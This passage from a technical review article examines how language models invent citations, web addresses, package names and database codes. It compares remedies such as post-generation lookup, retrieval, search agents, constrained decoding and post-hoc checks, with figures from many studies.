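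Even the lower rates may understate how badly the models recall papers. Naser reports that the models hallucinated 55.0% of citations when asked for seminal papers and 74.1% when asked for recent ones. The rate for all citations was about 42%, lower than either, presumably because it includes another set of prompts in which the models chose papers from a supplied list and so could copy them.

Naser found that agreement between models is a good sign that a paper exists. The databases contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Asking one model the same question three times also helped identify real papers. Citations that appeared in only one attempt matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Bombieri and colleagues had found a similar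 link between stable answers and accuracy for ontology codes.

If these figures include the prompts with a supplied list, some of the agreement comes from models copying that list, which would exaggerate the benefit. The method also favours famous papers, since several models are more likely to remember them. It is less safe for packages, because all five models in Churilov's study agreed on 104 names that did not exist. Two models are unlikely to invent the same long paper title by chance, but a package name may be only one or two obvious words.

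Asking for recent work makes recall harder. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-4o, on questions from many academic fields. When the researchers restricted the publication years, mostly to the last few years, they could confirm only 11.9% of Claude Sonnet's citations, down from 38.1%. The references looked no worse, because the model almost always gave a year in the requested range and kept to the correct format.

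### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in research papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the journal archive PubMed Central.

Their program first searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles, and the program cleaned up badly extracted titles and tried them again. This left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of these.

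An unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented, because the databases miss some real works and software sometimes misreads a title. But these problems existed before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore used it as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They estimated the excess with a regression, but the basic idea is:

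invented references ≈ all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before)

In August 2025, the excess on arXiv was 0.39% of references, or 3,353 invented references. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The data ended that month, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December and estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

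This method estimates a total without deciding whether any particular reference is invented, but it would also count anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. Two findings support the view that language models are the main cause. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), and so do individual papers with more of those signs. The total could also be too low, because a real title with invented coauthors or the wrong DOI counts as a match.

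Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many real ones, which makes the problem easy to miss. Peer review often misses it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

The rate of fabricated references seems to have kept rising. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a separate audit led by Topaz. It found that one in 2,828 papers cited a paper that did not exist in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and about one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The increase may be due to more researchers using models rather than to models getting worse. Neither audit shows which model wrote a reference or whether it could search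 the web.

### Web addresses from models that search

A model that has just searched the web could copy the address of a page it found, so it should rarely invent one. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked whether each cited address worked and, if it didn't, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They counted a dead address with no archived copy as hallucinated, although some of these could have been real pages that the archive never saved.

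Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were hallucinated by this measure. The average was 10.7% for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But there were only two deep research agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research hallucinated 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, less than most of the models with ordinary search, so more searching doesn't necessarily lead to more invented addresses.

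For four of the OpenAI models, none of the dead addresses had an archived copy. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch think these models may have generated some addresses rather than copying them from search results. When they gave three newer models a tool that checks addresses, the share of dead addresses in the final answers fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to less than 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

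A working link doesn't mean that the page supports the claim. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study in which Magesh and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, even though these tools search a database of cases before they answer.

### Bibliographic records from models that search

A full reference is harder to copy correctly than a web address because it has many parts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the BibTeX records of 931 papers. BibTeX stores each part of a reference, such as the year or DOI, in a separate field. The prompt gave the title and first author, and all three models could search the web.

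They scored up to nine fields per record. Of these fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of the records had no errors. A record had about eight scored fields, so if errors fell at random, about 23% of the records would have been fully correct (0.836⁸·³ ≈ 0.23). The actual share is higher because errors tend to cluster in the same records.

Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, got 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from another paper. For authors, the scoring checked only the first surname. Checking every surname lowered the share of correct author fields from 90.7% to 79.6%, partly because the models cut long author lists short.

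Rao and Callison-Burch divided the papers into three groups. The popular ones were among the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022, the little-cited ones dated from 2015 to 2025, and the recent ones from 2025 and 2026. The table shows the share of correct fields:

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Little cited | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
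| Recent | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% |

Accuracy fell by 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent papers. The drop was largest for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%, and DOIs fell from 90.0% to 52.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the errors didn't come from a failure to search. GPT-5 also wrote 49 records without searching, 48 of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of the fields right. This resembles the effect of exposure on ontology codes.

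But popular papers are also easier to find. Many websites repeat their details, whereas search engines and databases may not have indexed a recent paper yet. Rao and Callison-Burch found that GPT-5's accuracy on recent AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it should not have remembered either group. They attribute this drop to slow indexing, which could also explain part of the larger drop.

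Slow indexing probably isn't the whole explanation. The little-cited papers were mostly years old, yet the models did worse on them than on popular ones. In a later experiment, a lookup tool returned a record for 85.3% of queries about recent papers and 89.4% of queries about popular ones, so databases had records for most of the recent papers. But a web search may not find those records. Gemini's accuracy was 9.7 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower. Better search could explain much of that difference.

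Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the search services don't show whether a model copied a field from a web page or recalled it. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the models rely on memory. Researchers could test this directly by changing the page numbers in the search results and checking whether the model copies the new ones or gives the old ones. Gashkov and colleagues used a similar method when they replaced real codes with random numbers.

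### Correcting a reference in a separate step

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a remedy, a program they wrote called clibib. It takes a DOI, web address or title and fetches the paper's record from bibliographic databases, mostly as the publisher supplied it. It does not use a language model to write the record.

They first gave the program to GPT-5 and Claude as a tool alongside web search. In this single-stage version, the model had to find the paper, send its DOI or address to the tool, read the result and write the record in one process. GPT-5's share of fully correct records rose from 46.1% to 69.2%, and Claude's rose from 53.0% to 70.4%. But the models introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. Google's software didn't allow this combination of tools, so they left Gemini out of this test.

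The two-stage version started from the records the models had already written with web search. A program then fetched the database record and checked that its title was similar enough to the requested one. Next, the model had to compare the two records without tools. If they described the same paper, it was told to use the database's values and keep its own only where the database had none.

This raised fully correct records from 50.9% to 78.3% across the three models, and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the correct fields. The table shows the share of correct fields:

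| Model | Web search only | Single-stage | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

Rao and Callison-Burch think the two-stage version works better because the model doesn't have to search and revise at the same time. Comparing two short records is also a much simpler task. However, Claude filled in more of its missing fields with the single-stage version, 42.6% compared with 32.2%.

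However, the two versions also differ in how they find the paper. According to the published algorithm, the two-stage program takes the web address or DOI from the test data, while in the single-stage version the model has to find it. This makes the two-stage version much less likely to fetch the wrong record, which could explain why GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the fields it had taken from another paper in the two-stage version, compared with 15.1% in the single-stage version. A user who knows only a title and an author might see a smaller improvement. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same identifier.

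The answer key could also inflate the remedy's measured improvement, because much of it came from the same service that clibib uses. Rao and Callison-Burch checked for this by measuring the improvement only in fields of research where they had also consulted a second source. It was slightly larger there, 9.8 percentage points compared with 8.0 overall, which is somewhat reassuring. But in quantum computing, the second source contained only 22 of the 250 papers they first selected.

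In the two-stage version, the model still writes the final record and can miscopy it. For comparison, Rao and Callison-Burch cite a 2026 study by Szeider in which records exported directly from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, were fully correct 82.7% of the time. That study used different papers, so the small difference from 78.3% doesn't show which method is better.

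## How can an identifier be looked up instead of generated?

In post-generation memory retrieval (PGMR), a method from Sharma and colleagues, the model writes placeholders and a separate program replaces them with codes, so the model can't miscopy a code. This nearly eliminates invented identifiers, but the program can still insert a real code that belongs to something else. The same weakness affects the main alternatives, which are to search before the model writes, to put a whole vocabulary in the prompt, or to let the model search repeatedly as it works.

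### From a question to a finished query

Sharma and colleagues give the question "For which film was Sergei Eisenstein the film editor?" as an example of one that SPARQL can express. A model using PGMR would write roughly this, in simplified notation:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE { ?film relation1 entity1 . ?film relation2 entity2 . }
relation1 = film editor (person who edited the film)
entity1 = Sergei Eisenstein (Soviet film director)
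relation2 = instance of (class to which the item belongs)
entity2 = film (work made of moving images)
```

The second triple limits the results to films, since Eisenstein could also have edited something else.

The program has one store of entities and another of relations. It looks for "Sergei Eisenstein" among the entity labels, and if exactly one entry has that label, it takes the entry's code, Q8003. Suppose "film" matches two entries, one for motion pictures and one for thin layers of material. The program then computes an embedding of the model's label and description, and takes the entry with the nearest embedding, Q11424. It finds P1040 and P31 in the relation store in the same way, and the finished query is:

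```
SELECT DISTINCT ?film WHERE { ?film wdt:P1040 wd:Q8003 . ?film wdt:P31 wd:Q11424 . }
```

Matching names to knowledge base entries, called entity linking, adds little delay here. It takes about 0.0016 seconds per code, while Llama 3.1 8B takes 0.9 seconds to write a query.

The model does have to learn the format. Sharma and colleagues took existing pairs of questions and queries, replaced the codes with placeholders, and added labels and descriptions from Wikidata. They fine-tuned T5-small and Llama 3.1 8B on the result, and gave GPT-4o 25 examples in its prompt.

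### Searching before or after the model writes

Sharma and colleagues compared PGMR with direct generation, where the model writes the codes from memory, and with RAG. Their RAG system searches with the question itself and puts the ten nearest codes and their labels in the prompt. This search can miss a code the query needs. In one example, the question is which voice actresses in *South Park* are also singers. The prompt lists codes for *South Park*, "voice actor" and three performers, but none for "singer", so the model has to recall that code.

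The table shows results on about 6,000 test questions from LC-QuAD 2.0. A query counts as right if it matches the reference apart from variable names and the order of its parts. The answer score is an F1 score out of 100 for what the query returns:

| Model and method | Queries with a hallucinated code | All entity codes right | Whole query right | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, direct | 30.0% | 42.9% | 37.8% | 44.8 |
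| T5-small, RAG | 14.7% | 73.7% | 67.0% | 67.3 |
| T5-small, PGMR | 0.0% | 93.2% | 86.4% | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct | 89.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RAG | 7.2% | 90.2% | 81.4% | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PGMR | 0.0% | 94.3% | 87.8% | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 81.0% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o, RAG | 4.9% | 82.3% | 27.2% | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o, PGMR | 0.01% | 79.1% | 51.2% | 62.2 |

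In the first column, Sharma and colleagues count a code as hallucinated if it is missing from the program's store, which holds only the codes that occur in the dataset, not all of Wikidata. Most Wikidata numbers in the usual range belong to something, so many of the codes counted in Llama's 89.8% were probably real entries for things that the dataset never mentions. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten of Llama's queries contained an invented code. The measure also misses wrong codes that are in the store.

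PGMR's zeros follow almost directly from its design, because the program can insert only codes from the store. With PGMR, 5.7% of Llama's queries and 20.9% of GPT-4o's still had a wrong, missing or extra entity code. GPT-4o got all the entity codes right slightly more often with RAG than with PGMR.

Even so, GPT-4o wrote nearly twice as many fully correct queries with PGMR as with RAG. The two methods found entities about equally well, so most of this lead probably came from the structure of the queries. But the answer scores were only about three points apart, so many of the RAG queries that differed from the reference may still have returned the right answer. For the two fine-tuned models, PGMR led by similar amounts on both measures.

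In a second test, every question needed at least one code that was absent from the training data. When T5-small generated codes directly, its share of correct queries fell from 37.8% to 0.2%, which shows how much it had relied on codes memorized during fine-tuning. With PGMR, the share fell only to 81.6%, because the program's store still contained the codes that were new to the model. For Llama, PGMR's lead over RAG shrank to about two points (83.3% compared with 81.2%), so a model that copies well from a list gets much of the same protection from RAG.

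PGMR had less of an advantage on QALD-10, a set of 394 more complex questions. RAG found the right entity codes more often than PGMR for all three models, by 3 to 9 percentage points. PGMR still produced correct queries slightly more often, but for GPT-4o the difference (29.2% compared with 28.7%) is two questions. Sharma and colleagues suggest searching both before and after generation. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a related method that retrieves useful information before the model writes a query, then validates and refines the query.

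### Refusing when nothing fits

A search for the nearest entry always finds one, so if Eisenstein were missing from the store, the program would insert the closest entry, perhaps another Soviet director. To prevent this, Sharma and colleagues set a minimum similarity. If the best match for any placeholder falls below it, the program does not complete the query.

They tested this on Llama's queries by randomly deleting entity codes from the store, which made some questions unanswerable. A higher threshold made the program refuse more of the unanswerable questions but reduced the share of correct queries on the answerable ones. A similarity threshold of about 0.85 gave the best balance. That number depends on how the embedding model measures similarity, so the threshold would have to be set again for another system.

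A threshold gives little protection against namesakes, because the program doesn't compare descriptions when exactly one label matches. If the store lacked the singer Michael Jackson but contained another man of that name, the program could accept the other man's code. Comparing descriptions even when there is only one match would be a simple precaution.

Sharma and colleagues also enlarged the entity store to as much as nine times its original size by adding irrelevant Wikidata entries, and Llama's share of correct queries dropped by only about 4%. This is encouraging, but the enlarged store was still small. Even if each of the dataset's 30,000 questions had contributed three different entities to the original store, the enlarged one would hold less than 1% of Wikidata. The full knowledge base also contains far more entities that share a name than a sample of irrelevant entries is likely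 to.

### Putting the whole vocabulary in the prompt

If a vocabulary is small enough, a system can skip the search and give the model every term. This was seldom possible in 2023. Groza, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition*, tried to give GPT-4 the Human Phenotype Ontology, but its terms, which then numbered about 16,500, exceeded the model's input limit. They instead listed only the terms that occurred in their test texts. On 454 short notes from physical examinations, this raised GPT-4's F1 score from at most 0.47 to 0.75.

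A real system wouldn't know in advance which terms a text contains, so Groza and colleagues also tried incomplete lists. With a list of about 1,200 terms that included 45% of the ones needed, the score was 0.48, about the same as with no list. With terms drawn from a different set of texts, the score was 0.24, about half of what the model scored with no list. The prompt told the model to use the list, which may have discouraged it from giving codes it could recall.

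Newer models can read much longer prompts. Li, Dhal and colleagues (2026), in *MetaHarmonizer*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all 17,638 labels from one version of the Experimental Factor Ontology, a vocabulary for describing biomedical studies. The model had to find the right term for 888 descriptions from UK Biobank, a large health study. These descriptions often use everyday language, such as "blood clot in the lung" where the standard term is "pulmonary embolism". Li, Dhal and colleagues compared the model with their own program, OntologyMapper, on the same vocabulary:

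| Method | Right | Hallucinated | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, closed-book | 54.9% | 34.5% | 10.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, vocabulary in prompt | 63.7% | 6.0% | 30.3% |
| OntologyMapper | 83.0% | 0% | 17.0% |

The last column gives the remaining answers, assuming that every hallucinated answer was also wrong. OntologyMapper's hallucination rate is zero because it can choose only terms from the vocabulary. Supplying the list cut hallucinations by 28.5 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 8.8. Other errors, probably real terms with the wrong meaning, replaced most of the eliminated hallucinations. The hallucination rate alone would therefore make the improvement look much larger than it was.

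OntologyMapper works much like the lookup step in PGMR. It first looks for an exact match, then compares embeddings from a model trained on medical synonyms. If the best match has a low score, it also searches a dictionary of synonyms. It was right on 24.4% of the descriptions where Haiku with the vocabulary was wrong, while the reverse happened on 5.2%. It runs on an ordinary computer, whereas having Haiku process the long prompt for every description cost about $15 in total.

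Memory can also influence how models choose from a list. In another test, Li, Dhal and colleagues asked five Claude and Gemini models to match column names from cancer studies to 736 publicly documented standard names. The models got 83% to 90% right. When the researchers replaced the standard names with others that meant the same thing, the models' accuracy fell by 12 to 24 points, while the accuracy of a matching program that relied on similarity changed by no more than 3 points. Gashkov and colleagues saw a similar drop when they replaced Wikidata's codes with random numbers.

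### Ambiguous, missing and outdated entries

Entity linking is easy when a text uses the official label and only one entry has it. Abbreviations are harder because they may share no words with the label. *KnowsTFM* (2026) handles abbreviated column names by having a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, suggest Wikidata search phrases instead of codes. The model receives all of a dataset's column names together, so nearby clinical columns can help it expand "trestbps" to "resting blood pressure". It proposes three to seven phrases per column, which gives the search several chances to find the entry.

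Namesakes cause the opposite problem, because the search finds too many entries. Someone who asks when Michael Jackson died rarely adds that he was a singer, so a model using PGMR has to supply that description itself. It can probably do so for a celebrity but may lack the information for an obscure author. Lookup therefore still depends on parametric knowledge, though this knowledge consists of facts in ordinary words, which models recall best.

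Sometimes the right entry doesn't exist. The Human Phenotype Ontology lists signs and symptoms, and Groza and colleagues note that it has no entry for Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder. When they asked for phenotype codes from memory, GPT-4 consistently gave the disorder the code for "Poor wound healing", and GPT-3.5 gave it the code for "Decreased body weight". One of the prompts explicitly allowed the model to leave the code blank. Both codes are real, so the study's very low rate of invented codes doesn't include these mistakes.

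A similarity score can help people find such errors. OntologyMapper's scores ranked a correct match above an incorrect one 77% of the time on the UK Biobank descriptions and up to 94% of the time on easier collections, so a curator could check the low-scoring matches first. With a larger vocabulary of 33,230 terms, the right term for a UK Biobank description came first 78% of the time and was among the first five 89% of the time, so the curator could often correct a mistake by choosing from a short list. But none of these scores directly shows that an entry is missing.

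Knowledge bases also go out of date. Manda (2025), in *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, explains that experts update biomedical vocabularies largely by hand and can't keep up with new discoveries. A newly described disease may therefore have no code for some time, and the nearest existing code may be misleading. A lookup could also return an obsolete code that is still in the registry. Before searching, Li, Dhal and colleagues removed about 6,200 terms marked as obsolete from a collection of 39,460.

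Lookup makes updates easier. When curators add an entry, a PGMR system needs only its code, label, description and embedding, and the language model doesn't need retraining. But if the model has no information about the new entry, the user or a document has to provide enough to describe it.

### Agents that search as they work

PGMR searches once for each placeholder and never shows the model the results. An agent can call a search tool, read the results and search again before it writes the query. Saadé (2025) presented a Wikidata server that models can use in this way through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The server lets them search for entities, explore their properties and run SPARQL queries, and is partly meant to reduce hallucinated identifiers. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) describes TogoMCP,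 which offers similar access to about sixty databases.

Wisam and Li (2026) show in *KGVoyager* how an agent finds its codes one by one. They asked it to count the papers that Jake Grozdanovski had published at the International Conference on Software and Data Technologies, using DBLP, the computer science bibliography. The agent first searched for the classes "author", "paper" and "conference" and for the property that links a paper to its author. A search for "published" returned only properties for journals and books. The agent then found the codes for Grozdanovski and the conference, and inspected the conference's entry to find the property that links papers to it. It confirmed that property with another search. On its tenth tool call, it ran the query and got the answer, one paper.

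Wisam and Li tested KGVoyager with four language models on four specialized knowledge bases, none of which was Wikidata. KGVoyager had an average F1 score of 64.6 out of 100, compared with 60.9 for an earlier agent called GRASP, and cost 38% less. Scores depended far more on the model than on the agent. KGVoyager averaged 78.2 with GPT-6 Sol but 41.9 with GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model.

Better search helped weaker models most. KGVoyager normally searches by both matching words and comparing embeddings. When Wisam and Li used only word matching to search for classes and properties, GPT-OSS-120B's score on questions about soil carbon dropped from 46.9 to 20.4. In a similar test on government services, GPT-6 Sol's score fell by less than two points.

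They also examined 156 cases in which a model scored zero on a question in all three attempts. In 19% of them, the agent had searched for and found a real code, but for the wrong class, property or entity. One query used the code of a different author. In the largest group (36%), the agent produced no working query, mostly because it gave up, so the user at least got no false answer.

Choosing a property can be as hard as choosing an entity, because a property may have a suitable name but not apply to the item. *SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) addresses this by filtering the properties the agent sees. For many properties, Wikidata lists the types of item they apply to, and SAGA hides a property if none of the item's types are on its list. If the types are unknown, it keeps the property. SAGA had the highest F1 score in all nine of the paper's test settings and led the next best system on Wikidata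 by 2.4 to 20.3 points. But the filter could also hide the fact that a user wants. For the novel *The Call of the Wild*, it hides 12 of 24 properties, and the novel's entry uses all 12 of the hidden ones.

*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) prevents agents from searching with memorized identifiers. Its tools reject any identifier that hasn't appeared in the question or an earlier result. Because the questions contain no identifiers, an agent has to get each one from an earlier result before using it in a search, although it could still recall the final answer from memory.

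Four models were asked 50 questions that name an entity and 50 that describe it indirectly, for example as a race in the 1986 Formula One season at an unnamed street circuit. They got 31 to 46 of the first kind right, but only 9 to 28 of the second. Two of the models were also tested in a setting where they could write Python code to search and store the results. GPT-6 Luna's total rose from 49 to 61 out of 100, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 60 to 74.

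The improvement on the indirect questions came mainly from finding the right entity more often. With Python, GPT-6 Luna made an average of about 15,600 database calls per indirect question instead of 13, and reached the right entity on 35 of the 50 questions instead of 17. When it reached the right entity, it answered correctly only about half the time in both settings. So a model can find the right code and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. Chenene and colleagues told the models that every question had an answer, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would recognize that an entry is missing.

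## Can a model be restricted to identifiers that exist, and can other errors be caught?

PGMR prevents invented codes by having a program insert the real ones. Constrained decoding lets the model write the codes itself but blocks every token that can't lead to a real one. Both methods guarantee only that an identifier exists, so catching other errors takes further checks after the model has answered. Those checks can also reject correct identifiers.

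### Following a prefix tree

The software first stores all the valid identifiers in a prefix tree, where identifiers that begin with the same tokens share a path until they differ. Suppose a registry contains only four codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, and the tokenizer splits each code into "HP:000", three digits and a last digit. The tree is then:

```
HP:000
   133
      7   tremor
      2   dystonia
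   125
      1   ataxia
      0   seizure
```

As the model writes, the software follows its position in the tree. It sets the probability of every token outside the tree to zero and usually scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

restricted probability = original probability / total probability of the allowed tokens

Suppose a user asks for the code for tremor and the model is unsure. After "HP:000", it gives "133" a probability of 0.20 and "125" a probability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.50 goes to digits outside the tree. Scaling changes these to 0.40 and 0.60. After "133", the model gives "7" a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.10, which become 0.86 and 0.14. After "125", it gives "1" and "0" 0.10 each, which become 0.50 each. Multiplying along each path gives the third column of this table:

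| Code | Model alone | Restricted at each step | Restricted over whole codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP:0001337 (tremor) | 12% | 34% | 60% |
| HP:0001332 (dystonia) | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| HP:0001251 (ataxia) | 3% | 30% | 15% |
| HP:0001250 (seizure) | 3% | 30% | 15% |
| Any invented code | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The tree raises the chance of the right code from 12% to 34%, but it also raises the chance of a real code for something else from 8% to 66%. Without the tree, the model would have produced a nonexistent code 80% of the time. A simple registry check would have caught those errors, but it can't catch the errors the model makes with the tree, because those codes all exist.

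The last column shows the result of taking the model's original probabilities for the four complete codes and scaling only those to add up to 100%. The right code would then have a 60% chance. Restricting each step gives it a lower chance because the model picks the early digits before the tree rules out most of what could follow them. After "125", 80% of the probability goes to digits outside the tree, but by then only the codes for ataxia and seizure are left.

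Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, show that this bias can affect any model and can be large when the model gives most of its probability to invalid strings. In their example, a customer asks for soccer shoes, and the catalogue lists "used soccer shoes" and "soccer gloves" but not "soccer shoes". A model that begins with "soccer" has to recommend the gloves.

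The tree also has no path for "I don't know". A developer could add one, but the model would still have to choose it at the right times. Alternatively, the software could add up the real codes' probabilities before scaling and decline to answer when the total falls below a threshold. In the example, the four real codes together had only 20% of the original probability.

### Avoiding an early wrong turn

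Beam search reduces the risk of committing to the wrong digits by keeping several of the most probable partial answers and extending them all. In the tremor example, software that kept only one would follow "125" and could never reach the right code. Keeping two would let it also follow "133", and the code for tremor would rank first.

In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) combined beam search with a tree of about six million Wikipedia titles. Their system, GENRE, reads a passage in which one name is marked and writes the title of the matching article. It blocks invalid tokens but doesn't scale up the probabilities of the valid ones, which De Cao and colleagues found more effective. In the tremor example, this would leave the right code at 0.12 and the next most likely codes at 0.03, a much clearer lead than the 0.34 against 0.30 that scaling produces.

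Beam search also produces alternatives to the top result. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for searching scientific literature, keeps 50 partial identifiers at a time and returns all 50 results as a ranked list, so a reader can check the others if the first is wrong.

Ye and colleagues correct the bias differently, with a method called DISC. It draws a code using the tree, adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, and multiplies these totals together. It accepts the code with a probability equal to that product and otherwise draws again. In the example, it would accept a code that begins with "133" 35% of the time (0.50 × 0.70) and one that begins with "125" 10% of the time (0.50 × 0.20). With enough draws, the results approach the last column of the table.

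They tested DISC on linking names in text to Wikipedia articles, using a model that De Cao and colleagues had trained for this task. Without beam search, the model's average F1 score was 0.764 on its own, 0.768 with the tree and 0.800 with DISC. The tree helped more with a small Llama model that had seen only three examples of its task, finding Wikipedia entries relevant to a query. That model's relevance score rose from 0.340 to 0.600 with the tree and to 0.735 with DISC. A model with little training on valid names produces more invalid ones, which the tree blocks.

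### Names and codes

GENRE's average F1 score over six test sets was 79.6 out of 100 without restriction and 85.1 with the tree of all Wikipedia titles. Using a much smaller tree for each name, built from a supplied list of candidates, raised the score to 88.8. These tests include only names that have an entry in the knowledge base, so they don't show what happens when the right entry is missing.

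De Cao and colleagues also trained a version of GENRE to write a number for each article instead of its title. On a separate test set, it scored 68.5, compared with 88.8 for the version that wrote titles. The gap was about 20 points when the name in the text matched the title exactly, but only 5 points when the two had nothing in common. Much of the advantage of titles therefore comes from their resemblance to the names in the text, which the model can copy or adapt.

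An opaque code doesn't help the model in this way. Each branch of the tree leads only to more digits, so the model's choice between branches is only as good as its memory of the code. The tree may also block few errors. In tests by Bombieri and colleagues, most of GPT-4's wrong codes were real codes, which a tree would have allowed.

A system can avoid this problem by putting a vocabulary's labels in the tree instead of its codes. The model then generates a label such as "Tremor", and a program replaces it with its code. This requires every label to be unique. Wikipedia keeps its titles unique by adding a description in parentheses to those that would otherwise be the same.

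Readable names also make updates easier. Adding an entry to the tree doesn't require retraining the model. De Cao and colleagues tested this with 50 Wikipedia articles created after GENRE's training data ended. GENRE found all 19 whose titles matched the name in the text and 14 of the other 31. A new opaque code could be added to the tree just as easily, but the model couldn't connect it to what it stands for.

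Removing entries is also simple. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes trees that leave out valid items too old to be useful, and a medical system could leave out obsolete codes in the same way. But if the list is out of date, the tree will block correct identifiers that the list is missing.

### Restricting labels, packages and code

Commercial services may not accept a whole vocabulary. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) report in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* that OpenAI accepts a list of at most 1,000 permitted values, and Google's Gemini fails at about 120. The American version of ICD-10 has 74,719 codes. These limits are partly due to slow software, and Xu and Bouyarmane's own program can prepare a list of 100,000 strings in 67 milliseconds.

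They measured accuracy on much smaller sets of category labels. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, classified questions from bank customers. Without the tree, only 6.6% of its answers were valid labels, and 4.8% were correct. With the tree, every answer was valid but only 24.8% were correct, so about three quarters were real labels that didn't fit the question.

Restriction can also reduce accuracy. On another set of customer requests, the larger Qwen3-8B got 72.4% right without the tree and 63.0% with it. A model that has to start its answer with a label can't first work out which one fits. When Qwen3-8B could reason freely before choosing from the tree, it got 73.8% right.

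In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the method to Python packages. When the model writes the command `pip install`, their program restricts the package names that follow to the 706,618 on PyPI, and leaves the rest of the answer unrestricted. They tested it on five open models from 2023 and 2024, which had invented 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages they named. PackMonitor reduced this to zero for all five, but answers took 7% to 28% longer.

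With PackMonitor, four of the five models named almost as many packages as before, and the fifth named more. Liu and colleagues present this as a sign that PackMonitor preserves useful recommendations, but they checked only whether each package existed, so the models may have replaced some invented packages with real but unsuitable ones.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. A model asked to install Protocol Buffers, Google's data format, suggests "google-protobuf", which isn't on PyPI, instead of the correct name, "protobuf". Once the model has written "google-", the tree allows only real packages that begin that way, such as google-cloud-storage, so the model can no longer write "protobuf".

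The same problem occurs in code. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, restricted three small models to the documented functions and parameters of Python libraries. In one example, a model asked to draw a horizontal plot used a parameter that the library doesn't accept. With the restriction, it used valid parameters but still didn't produce the right plot.

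On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the restriction barely changed how often Qwen3-8B used nonexistent features (6.7% compared with 6.6%), but the share of problems it solved fell from 34.2% to 29.9%. Miranda-Pena and colleagues attribute such losses partly to incomplete documentation, which makes the software block code that would have worked. Results on the other models and tests were mixed.

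### What to check after the model answers

A program can also let the model write freely and check the result. Different checks catch different errors:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the identifier exist? | Invented codes, packages and links | Real identifiers for something else |
| Does its record match the description? | Wrong existing identifiers, wrong authors or dates | Namesakes with similar records, sources that don't support the claim |
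| Does the source support the claim? | Claims that the source doesn't make | Errors in the source itself |

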